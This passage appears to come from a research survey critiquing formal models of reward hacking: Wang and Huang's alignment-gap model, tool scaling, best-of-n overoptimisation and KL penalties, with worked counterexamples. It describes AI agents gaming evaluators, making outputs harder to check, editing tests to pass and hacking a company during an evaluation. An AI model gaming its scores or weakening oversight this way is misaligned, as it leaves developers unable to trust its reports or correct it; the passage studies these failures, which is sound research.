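Wang and Huang assume that λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Their result depends on λ being above 0. The upper limit hardly matters, because at λ = 1 the agent gives unmeasured qualities no effort, which only worsens the shortfall if the designer wanted some effort spent on them.

They support it with Axiom 3, which states that the agent's effort responds to the evaluation, and they write that "denying Axiom 3 is denying alignment itself". This has some merit, because training on evaluations would be pointless if no change to the evaluation ever changed a model's behaviour.

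But this argument shows only that training changes the model, not that the trained model still gives weight to the score at the expense of the true objective. Suppose developers reward accurate answers to a thousand questions, and the model learns to answer every question accurately, including those nobody grades. The evaluation shaped this model, but its λ is 0. Someone who believes that λ can reach 0 is therefore not denying alignment, because they believe that alignment training can fully succeed.

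In Wang and Huang's formula, an agent with λ = 0 would behave the same under any reward rates, so they could correctly answer that it would not be responding to the evaluation. But the formula gives the true objective whatever weight the agent doesn't give to the evaluation. An agent that ignored the evaluation completely would therefore already choose the first-best, and evaluation could only make things worse. This is odd, since developers train models because untrained ones do not already do what they want.

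A different starting point can reverse the result. Suppose a model that has only learned to predict text puts a weight of 1 on fluency and 0 on accuracy, while the designer values both equally. The evaluation rewards only accuracy, at a rate of 1, and training leaves the model with an equal mixture of its old weights and the new reward. The effective weights are then 0.5 and 0.5, so the agent chooses the first-best. Measuring only accuracy corrected the model's original bias towards fluency. An exact correction would be a coincidence, but an evaluation that offsets an existing bias seems more realistic than an untrained model that already shares the designer's goals.

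The proof also needs λ to be the same for every quality. Wang and Huang suggest that λ may fall on specific dimensions as models absorb rules that developers used to enforce from outside. Proposition 1 can then fail, although they say it stays intact. For example, suppose accuracy and honesty each have a true weight of 1. The evaluation gives accuracy a weight of only 0.5, with λ = 0.5, so its effective weight is 0.75. The evaluation ignores honesty, but the model has largely absorbed honesty as a value, so λ is 0.1 there and the effective weight is 0.9. Honesty then receives 59% of the effort, more than the 50% it gets in the first-best.

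The paper proposes measuring λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, but no one has yet done this. Wang and Huang also propose a consistency test from economics, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. In its simplest form, if an agent once chose A when it could have afforded B, it must never choose B when A would have cost less. If an agent's use of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) passes this test under varying budgets and prices, the agent behaves as if it were maximising something. The test cannot show what that is, because an agent with λ = 0 would pass, and so would one that maximised only flattery.

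A positive λ is still a sensible guess for any model trained on imperfect scores. How much it matters depends on its size. In the previous section's table, the loss was only 0.1% when λ was 0.1.

### Effort that serves two purposes

In the 2026 model, effort spent on one quality doesn't improve any other. Wang and Huang concede that this may be wrong. Careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so effort aimed at a measured quality may also improve an unmeasured one. They claim that such overlap reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, as long as some unmeasured quality is imperfectly correlated with every measured one. They don't prove this claim, and an older result contradicts it.

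*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies an evaluator who sees only certain features of what an agent does and wants to encourage a particular kind of effort. In the main example, a teacher sees a student's test and homework marks and wants the student to study, but the student can also cheat on the test or copy the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 to the student's effective effort on the test, an hour of copying adds 3 on the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 on each.

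If only the test counts, the student cheats. If the test and homework count equally, and marks rise in proportion to effective effort, an hour of cheating or copying is worth 3 and an hour of studying is worth 4, so the student spends the whole budget on studying. With marks still proportional to effective effort, the student does this whenever the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade. The teacher never observes learning, and the student could raise either mark without learning anything, so marks are imperfectly correlated with learning. Yet even a student with no interest in learning (λ = 1) studies as much as the teacher could wish.

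Kleinberg and Raghavan give an exact condition for when this is possible. Take one unit of the desired effort and ask for the smallest total amount of effort, spread over any actions at all, that would do at least as much for every feature. This amount is the substitutability of the desired effort. It can never exceed 1, since one unit of the desired effort matches itself. (They write it as κ, a letter that Wang and Huang use for something unrelated, the share of quality dimensions left unmeasured.)

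If substitutability is below 1, the agent can replace the desired effort with a smaller amount of other effort and use what it saves to score higher. No evaluation can then induce any of the desired effort, as long as better features never lower the score and improving at least one of them always raises it. If substitutability equals 1, some fixed weighting of the features makes it optimal for the agent to put its entire budget into the desired effort.

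In the classroom, matching one hour of studying takes two thirds of an hour of cheating plus two thirds of an hour of copying. Together these take more than an hour, so substitutability is 1 and the teacher can get the student to study. If studying added only 1 to each piece of work, a third of an hour of each would match it. Substitutability would then be two thirds, and no grading scheme based on these marks could get the student to study.

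The condition doesn't depend on the size of the budget or on how quickly returns diminish, although the right weights do. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that whenever some evaluation of this kind works, a simple weighted sum works too. So if the condition fails, a more elaborate formula won't help, and the evaluator has to observe new features.

Encouraging a mixture of efforts is harder. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) applies the framework to language models and treats a prompt as a reward that can refer only to coarse features of the output. In one example, each of two desired characteristics raises its own feature by 1, and a third characteristic raises both features by 0.6. A single reward can elicit either desired characteristic, but not an even mixture of the two, because half a unit of each (one unit in total)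 raises both features by 0.5, and the model can achieve the same with about 0.83 units of the third.

Limits on what a model can do sometimes help. In another of their examples, the desired characteristic raises each of two features by only 0.2, while two undesirable characteristics each raise a different one of those features by 1. The model would normally avoid the desired characteristic. But if it cannot produce the undesirable ones without at least as much of the desired one, rewarding either feature makes it produce equal amounts of desired and undesirable characteristics.

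The classroom result assumes that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each feature, and that the agent optimises perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for agents that do not fully understand the evaluation or how their effort affects the features. Developers of language models rarely have a complete list of the ways to earn a high score, so they can seldom confirm that the condition holds. But Wang and Huang's assumption of separate efforts is implausible for these models, and without it an unmeasured quality may or may not suffer.

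### Qualities that need each other

In the model, the designer adds up the weighted qualities. Wang and Huang extend this to other objectives by replacing each weight with a slope, but the extension can fail when qualities are valuable only in combination.

Suppose a developer wants a program with features, documentation and speed. Undocumented features are useless, and so is documentation for missing features, so the true objective is speed plus twice the lower of the other two qualities. The evaluation measures only features, with r = 1 and λ = 0.5. The first-best allocation gives each quality a third of the effort. The agent instead gives 41% each to features and documentation, and 18% to speed.

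Documentation therefore gains effort even though nobody measures it. The agent partly shares the designer's objective, and the reward for features makes documentation more worthwhile. The true value is still 1.5% below the first-best, but Proposition 1's prediction about which qualities lose effort is wrong for documentation. (An objective that takes the lower of two numbers has a kink, but a smooth approximation behaves almost identically.)

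### What the distortion index ranks

Wang and Huang's Corollary 1 uses the distortion index, the effective weight of a quality divided by its true weight, to predict which qualities an agent will favour. It assumes that all qualities have the same production curve. According to one part of the corollary, a measured quality with an index above 1 receives more effort than in the first-best. The following example, in which λ is 0.9, shows that this is false.

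| Quality | True weight | Reward rate | Distortion index | Share of effort in first-best | Share the agent gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1.1 | 1.09 | 33% | 1.4% |
| Agreeable tone | 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 33% | 98.6% |
| Candour | 1 | unmeasured | 0.1 | 33% | 0.01% |

The agent values accuracy 9% more than the designer does, but it values tone about nine times as much as the designer does, and the two compete for one budget. The proof compares each effective weight with the true weight and leaves out this competition. By the formula in the previous section, accuracy or tone gains effort here only if its effective weight is more than 5.3 times its true weight, not just larger than it.

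The error can also go the other way. Suppose two qualities each have a true weight of 1, the evaluation rewards only one of them, with a weight of 0.9, and λ = 0.5. The measured quality has an index of 0.95, so Corollary 1 predicts that it loses effort, but it receives 78% of the effort instead of 50%.

According to another part of the corollary, a quality with a higher index receives more effort than one with a lower index. The proof assumes that the true weights are equal, a condition missing from the corollary. Suppose accuracy has a true weight of 10 and a reward rate of 10, tone has a true weight of 1 and a reward rate of 3, and the evaluation ignores a third quality with a true weight of 1. At λ = 0.5, accuracy has an index of 1 and tone an index of 2, but accuracy receives 96% of the effort and tone 4%.

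The index is a better guide to how effort changes relative to the first-best. In this example, the first-best shares are 1% for tone and 98% for accuracy. Tone gets almost four times its share, while accuracy gets slightly less than its share.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a "distortion index" based on Wang and Huang's theory but calculated differently. The user labels each test in an evaluation with the qualities it covers. Each quality then scores 1 minus the ratio of its coverage to that of the best-covered quality. A high score indicates neglect, the reverse of the original index. The calculation does not use reward rates. If the tests covered accuracy and tone equally and candour not at all, the three qualities in the table would score 0, 0 and 1. The library would correctly flag candour but give no warning about accuracy, which receives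 1.4% of the effort.

### The assumptions side by side

The last row concerns only Corollary 1.

| Assumption | What can happen without it | Plausibility for language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The evaluation completely ignores at least one quality | A score equal to the true objective causes no loss, and a nearly correct one causes a small loss | Plausible for many evaluations, but needs checking in each case |
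| Every measured quality earns a positive reward | A penalised quality can lose more effort than an unmeasured one | Usually true, but false where developers use penalties |
| Some unmeasured quality deserves effort | Agent and designer both abandon it, with no loss | Doubtful for a single simple request, very likely across a whole deployment |
| Effort is scarce and always improves quality | The agent finishes every quality, with no loss | Plausible for long, open-ended tasks and doubtful for short ones |
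| λ is above 0 | The agent chooses the first-best | Likely, but nobody has measured its size |
| Apart from the evaluation, the agent follows the true objective | An incomplete evaluation can correct a bias the model already had | Doubtful |
| λ is the same for every quality | An unmeasured quality can gain effort | Doubtful |
| Effort on one quality does not help another | Rewards for observed features can induce all the desired unobserved effort | Implausible |
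| The values of the qualities add up | An unmeasured quality can gain effort if a measured one depends on it | Doubtful, since a clear answer is worth little if it is wrong |
| All true weights are equal, and an index of 1 is the dividing line | The index can misjudge which qualities get the most effort and which lose out | Implausible |

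## Whether more tools make reward hacking worse

Developers increasingly give language models tools, meaning programs the model can call, such as a web search or a code interpreter. In Proposition 2, Wang and Huang argue that as the number of tools grows, coverage (the share of quality dimensions that the evaluation measures) falls towards zero. They conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit. Their assumptions imply the fall in coverage, but the conclusion about severity also requires a premise about what happens to the reward as coverage falls.

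### Why coverage falls

Each tool adds at least one quality dimension, which is whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent passes its search results to the code interpreter in the right form. Axiom 5 turns this into a formula:

N ≥ T + α × T(T − 1)/2

Here T is the number of tools, N is the number of quality dimensions and α is the share of tool pairs that interact. Doubling a large toolset roughly quadruples the number of dimensions.

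Wang and Huang also assume that checking each dimension uses at least some fixed amount of the evaluation budget. If that budget grows more slowly than T², the share of dimensions it can cover tends to zero. They expect budgets to grow this slowly because connecting a new tool takes about the same work however many tools there already are, while testing it against all the others takes more work each time.

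In the table, 20% of pairs interact and the developer can afford one check per tool (own calculation).

| Tools | Pairs | Interacting pairs | Quality dimensions | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 19 | 53% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 990 | 1,090 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 99,900 | 100,900 | 1% |

The first two rows are realistic. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found toolsets ranging from one tool to more than a hundred. But we can infer little about any particular toolset from a theorem about the limit. For example, with ten checks per tool instead of one, coverage would still be 92% at 100 tools.

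The quadratic growth depends on α staying constant. At α = 20%, a tool interacts with about two others in a set of 10 and about 200 others in a set of 1,000. If each tool instead interacted with four others however large the set, there would be three quality dimensions per tool, and one check per tool would cover a third of them at any size (own calculation). Wang and Huang exclude α = 0 because combining tools would then be pointless, but they don't consider an α that shrinks as the toolset grows. Interactions among three or more tools could make the number of dimensions grow faster than quadratically.

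A single check can also cover many pairs. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tests agents in simulated apps, such as those for messaging, shopping and share trading. The hardest tasks require more than 30 tools, which form at least 435 pairs. The benchmark compares the final state of the apps with the correct one, so it can detect an unwanted change whichever pair of tools caused it. Evaluation still takes a lot of work, since the researchers had to write all 47 tasks and their solutions by hand, and each task covers only the interactions that arise in it. But the work need not grow in proportion to the number of pairs.

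### Less coverage can mean a smaller loss

According to the last part of Proposition 2, an agent with enough tools has more distortion than any system with a given level of coverage. The proof relies on Proposition 1 for the claim that distortion always grows as coverage falls. But Proposition 1 compares an agent with the first-best under one evaluation, and does not compare evaluations with different coverage.

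A numerical example shows that the step can fail. Suppose every quality dimension has a true weight of 1, quality is the square root of effort, and the alignment gap λ is 0.9. The loss is the agent's shortfall as a share of the first-best (own calculation, using the cosine formula given earlier).

| Coverage | Effort on measured dimensions if each earns r = 1 | Loss if each earns r = 1 | Loss if the total reward is fixed |
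| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 99% | 23% | 26% |
| 1/10 | 92% | 42% | 65% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 23% | 89% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 4% | 96% |

With r = 1, the loss rises and then falls. The effective weight is 1 for a measured dimension and 0.1 for an unmeasured one, so the agent puts 100 times as much effort into each measured dimension. But when only one dimension in a thousand is measured, the other 999 still receive 91% of the effort. The agent divides that effort equally among them, as the designer would, so its overall choice is close to the first-best. An evaluation that measures very few dimensions therefore does little to distort the choices of an agent that partly shares the true objective.

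In this example the loss peaks at a coverage of about 9%. For the toolsets in the previous table, the loss is 21% with 10 tools, 42% with 100 and 23% with 1,000. Wang and Huang's prediction therefore holds for the sizes of most real toolsets, although their proof does not establish it. With λ = 0.5 the prediction fails at a much smaller number of tools, because the loss peaks at 6% with 21 tools and falls to 3% with 100 (own calculation).

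### When the same reward rests on fewer checks

In the last column of the table, the total reward stays equal to the sum of the true weights and is divided among the measured dimensions. Each measured dimension has r = 2 when half the dimensions are measured, and r = 1,000 when one in a thousand is. In the second case, the agent puts nearly all its effort into the measured dimensions, and the loss approaches 100%.

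The missing premise is therefore about how fast the reward for each measured dimension grows, relative to its true weight, as coverage falls. In this example, the reward must grow in proportion to one over the square root of coverage to keep the loss from eventually disappearing, so if coverage falls to a hundredth of its former level, the reward must rise about tenfold. The loss approaches 100% if the reward keeps growing faster than this and zero if it keeps growing more slowly (own calculation). Proposition 2 includes no condition on these rewards. It also needs λ not to fall too far as developers add tools.

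Training often uses a score with a fixed range, which resembles the case of a fixed total. A coding agent's score might be the share of tests its program passes, so the highest possible score is 1 however many tests there are and however large the program is. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 programming tasks, gave agents an average of 53 visible tests for the shortest tasks and 54 for the longest, although the reference programs for the longest were about nine times the size. If the true value of a correct program is also on a scale from 0 to 1, then as programs grow and the number of tests stays the same, each test keeps its share of the reward while each quality dimension's share of the true value shrinks.

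Giving a constant reward per dimension resembles awarding one point for each check and leaving the rest of the agent's training alone. This seems less common, so the growing loss probably better describes systems trained mainly on one score. But in the model, more effort on a measured dimension always earns more reward, whereas more effort on a test that already passes earns nothing more. The agents in SpecBench passed nearly all the visible tests, so an agent that cared at all about the true objective would have had a reason to spend its remaining effort elsewhere.

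The same gap affects Corollary 2, in which Wang and Huang claim that wider coverage and a smaller λ are complements. This implies that a developer gains more by reducing λ when coverage is lower. They offer an intuition instead of a proof. In the example with a fixed total reward, reducing λ from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 15 percentage points at a coverage of one half and by 21 points at one tenth, but only 9 points at one hundredth (own calculation). At one hundredth, the reward on the few measured dimensions is so large that reducing the agent's attachment to it makes little difference. With r = 1, the benefit also rises and then falls as coverage decreases.

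### Experiments with more and fewer tools

To test directly whether more tools make reward hacking worse, Wang and Huang propose giving the same base model toolsets of different sizes and measuring aspects of quality that the evaluation doesn't cover. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published such an experiment.

Several experiments vary the number of tools but measure only how well the agent does its task. *ToolDreamer* (2025) gave models between 10 and 128 tools by adding irrelevant ones, and performance stayed fairly steady until the models reached limits on how many tools they could take in. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites a stress test with 49 to 741 tools in which performance fell by 7% to 85%. When Li and colleagues added irrelevant tools, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse once there were more than 300, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely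 held up. Picking the wrong tool from a long list is a selection error, which is different from reward hacking, where an agent neglects what nobody measures.

Li and colleagues also report side effects, meaning changes the agent should not have made, as a percentage of the changes the task required. This percentage comes closer to reflecting unmeasured quality.

| Tools available | Gemini 3 Flash: work completed | Gemini 3 Flash: side effects | Claude Opus 4: work completed | Claude Opus 4: side effects |
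| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 22% | 2.8% | 22% | 2.3% |
| 60 | 42% | 3.0% | 41% | 3.6% |
| More than 300 | 86% | 4.4% | 75% | 7.4% |

Side effects rose with the number of tools, but so did the work the agents completed. Relative to completed work, side effects fell by more than half for Gemini and hardly changed for Claude (own calculation). The smaller toolsets also differed in quality, because a search program selected tools by their similarity to the request and probably left out some the agent needed. The figures therefore neither support nor refute Proposition 2.

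*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) compared four models with and without tools on a long series of document-editing tasks. On average, the models did 6% more damage to the documents when they had tools. The paper suggests this is partly because models with tools had more text to keep track of, as they read two to five times as much input.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. They compared a minimal setup with a fuller one that had four tools. Models cheated more with the fuller setup when repairing software, and most did so on programming puzzles too. On the puzzles, however, the fuller setup also allowed 25 turns instead of 10. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models cheated more because their training had mostly used setups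 with tools, an explanation that doesn't depend on the number of turns.

SpecBench provides the best evidence about interactions, though it varies program size instead of the toolset. Its visible tests checked each feature separately, while its hidden tests combined features in ways the instructions required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was at most 21 percentage points for tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points in the worst case.

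Zhao and colleagues give an explanation similar to the one Wang and Huang would give, that connections between features multiply faster than tests of single features. But program size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in their fitted trend. The agent may also fail a hidden test because it could not make the features work together, rather than because it put its effort elsewhere. The gap was larger for weaker models, which fits this second explanation.

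Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, kept the toolset fixed and tested agents on chains of up to seven tasks. Exploits were rare in short chains, jumped at five steps and then levelled off. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against data the agent could not see, and Thaman attributes the jump to this. If the number of interactions were the main cause, exploits would probably have risen more smoothly and kept rising at six and seven steps.

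The software library *reward-lens* assumes that distortion grows with the number of tools. It multiplies each quality's distortion score by a factor that increases with the number of tools, and caps the result at 1. The factor is about 6.6 for 10 tools and 93 for 100, so with 100 tools any quality with an initial score above 0.011 gets the maximum (own calculation). The factor is labelled a heuristic in the library, and because the growth is assumed, the library's output is not evidence for it.

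### When it pays to weaken the evaluation

In both propositions, the agent takes the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime. In what they call the Campbell regime, the agent spends some of its effort making its outputs harder to assess, so the evaluation covers fewer dimensions. For example, an agent might write a report so intricate that raters give up checking its sources.

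They offer two conjectures about this regime, using the effort budget as the measure of capability:

- There is a threshold of capability below which the agent spends nothing on weakening the evaluation and above which it spends something.
- If the change at the threshold is sharp enough, true value rises with capability up to the threshold and may then fall for a while. Wang and Huang call this range a capability trap.

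They connect the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough. In their version, the agent's objective stays the same and only its budget grows, which changes what is worth doing.

The argument for a threshold rests on diminishing returns. An agent with a small budget gains more from improving quality than from weakening the evaluation. As the budget grows, further work on quality adds less, until weakening the evaluation becomes the better use of effort. Wang and Huang acknowledge that a complete proof would have to show that the net benefit of weakening the evaluation changes in only one direction as capability grows. Without that step, the benefit could switch between positive and negative several times, leaving no single threshold.

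The argument also assumes that an agent can gain from lower coverage. It can't if each measured dimension keeps the same reward, because removing one from the evaluation then only removes a source of reward. However capable the agent was, it would be working to make itself worse off by its own objective (own observation).

Both conjectures can hold if the total reward is fixed. Suppose there are ten equally valuable dimensions, the evaluation measures five of them, λ is 0.9 and the measured dimensions share a total reward of 10. For 10 units of effort, the agent can stop the evaluation from measuring one dimension, which raises the reward for each of the other four from 2 to 2.5. This is worthwhile once the agent's budget exceeds about 55 units. At that point the true value drops from 17.4 to 14.2, and it doesn't recover until the budget reaches about 77 (own calculation).

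In practice, the effect of more tools depends a lot on how evaluators score what they can't check. If raters mark a report out of ten and ignore the sources they can't follow, everything else in the report counts for more, so an agent can gain by making its sources obscure. The agent gains nothing from this if raters give no credit for claims they can't verify. Thaman's benchmark gives no credit to agents that crash the grader or produce output it can't read.

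Wang and Huang also assume that coverage never rises with capability and may fall even if the agent doesn't try to weaken the evaluation, because more capable agents produce more complex work. This seems hard to reconcile with the second conjecture, under which true value rises until the agent reaches the threshold, because such a fall in coverage might make true value start to decline sooner (own observation).

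In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, so the incident illustrates the conjecture, though it doesn't test it.

Testing this would require measuring how much effort agents of different capability put into weakening an evaluation. Existing comparisons measure other things, and their results are mixed. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between scores on visible and hidden tests for stronger models. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Much of the cheating involved editing the tests. Wang and Huang's definition of the Campbell regime excludes this, because the agent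 changes the evaluator's code instead of making its own work harder to judge.

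## How much optimisation it takes to do harm

Most of the theorems so far describe an agent that has finished optimising, but developers usually stop well before that. To find out whether stopping early helps, we need theorems that describe how the true reward changes as optimisation pressure increases.

### Picking the best of n answers

Best-of-n selection is the easiest kind of optimisation pressure to analyse. It draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

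Only the ranking of scores matters here. Define an answer's rank as the share of the model's possible answers that score lower, so that ranks run from 0 to 1. If Q(u) is the average true reward of answers at rank u, the average true reward of best-of-n is:

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

The factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ puts nearly all its weight on the top ranks once n is large. At n = 64, the winning answer has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1%.

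Gui, Shao and colleagues show in *Whether or Where?* (2026) that V can fall as n grows only if Q falls over some range of scores, meaning that higher-scoring answers in that range are worse on average than lower-scoring ones. A single misranked pair of answers is not enough. Going from one answer to two changes the average true reward by twice the covariance between rank and true reward (own calculation), so this raises the reward whenever that covariance is positive.

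Suppose the true reward equals the rank for the bottom 95% of answers, then drops steadily from 0.95 to 0 over the top 5%. In the last column of the table, the same kind of flaw affects only the top 1% (own calculation).

| Answers drawn | True reward, top 5% flawed | True reward, top 1% flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 14 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
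| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With the first proxy, the true reward peaks at 6 answers and falls below that of a randomly chosen answer at 31. With the second, it peaks at 14 and falls below that level at 159. A developer who tested the second proxy only up to n = 14 would see steady improvement. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a flaw in the top fraction δ of ranks has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, so no finite pool of test answers can rule out a decline at some larger n.

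### A theorem about a single peak

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* claims in its "inevitability" theorem that V either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Besides the familiar rise and fall, this allows true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The theorem covers any bounded true reward and any selection method, such as best-of-n, in which more pressure always raises the odds of a higher score against a lower one.

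The theorem is false as stated. Suppose an answer has a true reward of 1 if its rank lies between 0.4 and 0.7 or between 0.999 and 0.9999, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is 0.30 with one answer, 0.33 with two, 0.02 with 20, 0.70 with 2,500 and almost 0 with 100,000, so it changes direction three times (own calculation). The proof relies on a result that limits how often the average of a fixed function can change sign as pressure increases, but the function in the proof changes with the pressure.

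Gui and colleagues give a condition that fixes this. If Q has a single peak, so does V, and in general V never has more turning points than Q. The counterexample fails the condition because its Q has two peaks. A real reward model's Q is probably bumpy, but best-of-n averages over many ranks and can smooth out small bumps.

### Finding the peak

The same 2025 paper offers an algorithm called HedgeTune for choosing n. The developer collects a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, converts the scores to ranks and solves for the n at which one more answer stops helping:

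∫ Q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The left side is the slope of V. In the example with a flawed top 5%, the solution rounds to 6. If Q has several peaks, the equation has several solutions, and some of them are local minima.

Gui and colleagues instead calculate V for every n up to the size of the test pool and stop at the first n where another answer brings no gain. This rule is optimal if Q has a single peak. In the two-hump example, the rule would stop at two answers, with a true reward of 0.33, and miss the higher peak.

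Both methods need true rewards for at least a sample of answers. Developers can sometimes get these from a judge that is too expensive to run on every answer. Neither method works where nobody can tell which answers are good.

A developer can also apply weaker selection with soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports a test on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a proxy that was correct except among the top-scoring answers, whose order it reversed. With the top 5% reversed, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

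### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains why the highest-scoring answers can be worse than those just below them. It treats the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error, and considers how often extreme errors occur. An error is light-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks at least exponentially as x grows, as it does for the normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if the chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, a very high score usually reflects both high quality and luck. When it is heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation for such a score is ordinary quality and one enormous error.

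The table gives the average true quality of the selected answer, in standard deviations above the model's average (own calculation). Quality is normally distributed. In the third column, the grader's error is also normally distributed, with the same spread as quality. In the last column, the grader scores every answer correctly except for 1% of answers, where a fault replaces the score with a huge random number.

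| Answers drawn | Perfect proxy | Normal error | 1% of scores faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The grader with normal error loses 29% of the possible gain at every n, but quality never declines. The faulty grader eventually loses the whole gain, but at n = 10 it is the better of the two, so a developer who compared the graders under light optimisation would choose the wrong one for heavy optimisation.

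Even in the last column, quality after selection has fallen from its peak only to the original model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

Gui and colleagues add a case between these two, in which the true reward has an upper limit and the error follows a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exactly exponentially. True reward then rises to a plateau below the maximum. Suppose half of all answers are correct, correct answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, and the error has a scale of 1. As n grows, the share of best-of-n picks that are correct levels off at 73% (own calculation from their formula). Some 2026 training runs, described in a later section, also levelled off, though other mechanisms could produce the same shape.

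The amount of optimisation it takes for heavy-tailed errors to do harm varies a lot. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from the Student-t family, which are all heavy-tailed but to different degrees. The heaviest tails caused clear declines before n = 512, but the lightest caused none in that range, even though in theory the gain must eventually disappear.

### Why a penalty on distance can fail

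Developers who train a model on a proxy reward usually penalise it for moving away from the starting model. The standard measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. Developers hope that staying close to the starting model will keep the new model in the region where the proxy is accurate.

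Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed error in the proxy reward. Some policy can reach any given average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the original model stays as close to zero as one likes. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises the average proxy reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.02. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers achieves the same rise at a KL divergence of 0.0003 (own calculation). The penalty is tiny because the model behaves as before almost all the time, and true quality barely changes for the same reason.

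With normal error of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112 (own calculation). Here the penalty works. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy under the penalty reaches any level of true quality as the penalty weakens.

The heavy-tail result shows that bad policies with high proxy reward exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely move far from the starting model in ways that could also raise quality. Limiting the size of the reward would remove the problem but can create another. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

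Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of rewards, including some heavy-tailed ones, the average proxy reward of best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. The proxy reward therefore can't become very large while the policy barely changes. The gain in true reward can still disappear, as in the last column of the table above. Capping the scores doesn't prevent this, because best-of-n uses only their order, and a cap can at most turn the top scores into ties.

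### Errors that depend on quality

All the reassuring results above assume that the error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues show with an example that it is not enough for the errors to have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. In their example, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for middling answers (quality between −1 and 1), whose scores carry normally distributed error with a variance of 4.

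Very high scores nevertheless come almost entirely from middling answers. Answers scoring above 2 have an average quality of 0.57, but those scoring above 3 average only 0.34 (own calculation). As the threshold rises, the average tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better middling answers still reach a given score more easily (own calculation). Their point still holds, because quality would grow without limit if errors of this kind were independent.

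Selection can also leave the user worse off than no selection. Gui and colleagues prove that if a grader's errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on the answer's quality, best-of-n with very large n selects answers of the quality where the errors vary most. If the grader is most erratic about the worst answers, best-of-n therefore selects the worst answers. In one of their simulations, this pushed the true reward below that of random selection by n = 512. Accuracy at ranking pairs of answers was still 83% in one of the failing cases, so it was a poor warning sign.

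*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, a paper on tasks with right and wrong answers, gives a rough formula for when the trouble starts. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) assumes normal scores, with correct answers scoring higher on average but wrong answers more spread out. Accuracy first rises with n and later falls. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at about:

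n* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000 (own calculation). A modest change in the grader can therefore move the start of the decline from almost immediately to a value of n that nobody would use.

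### From the 2023 curves to later measurements

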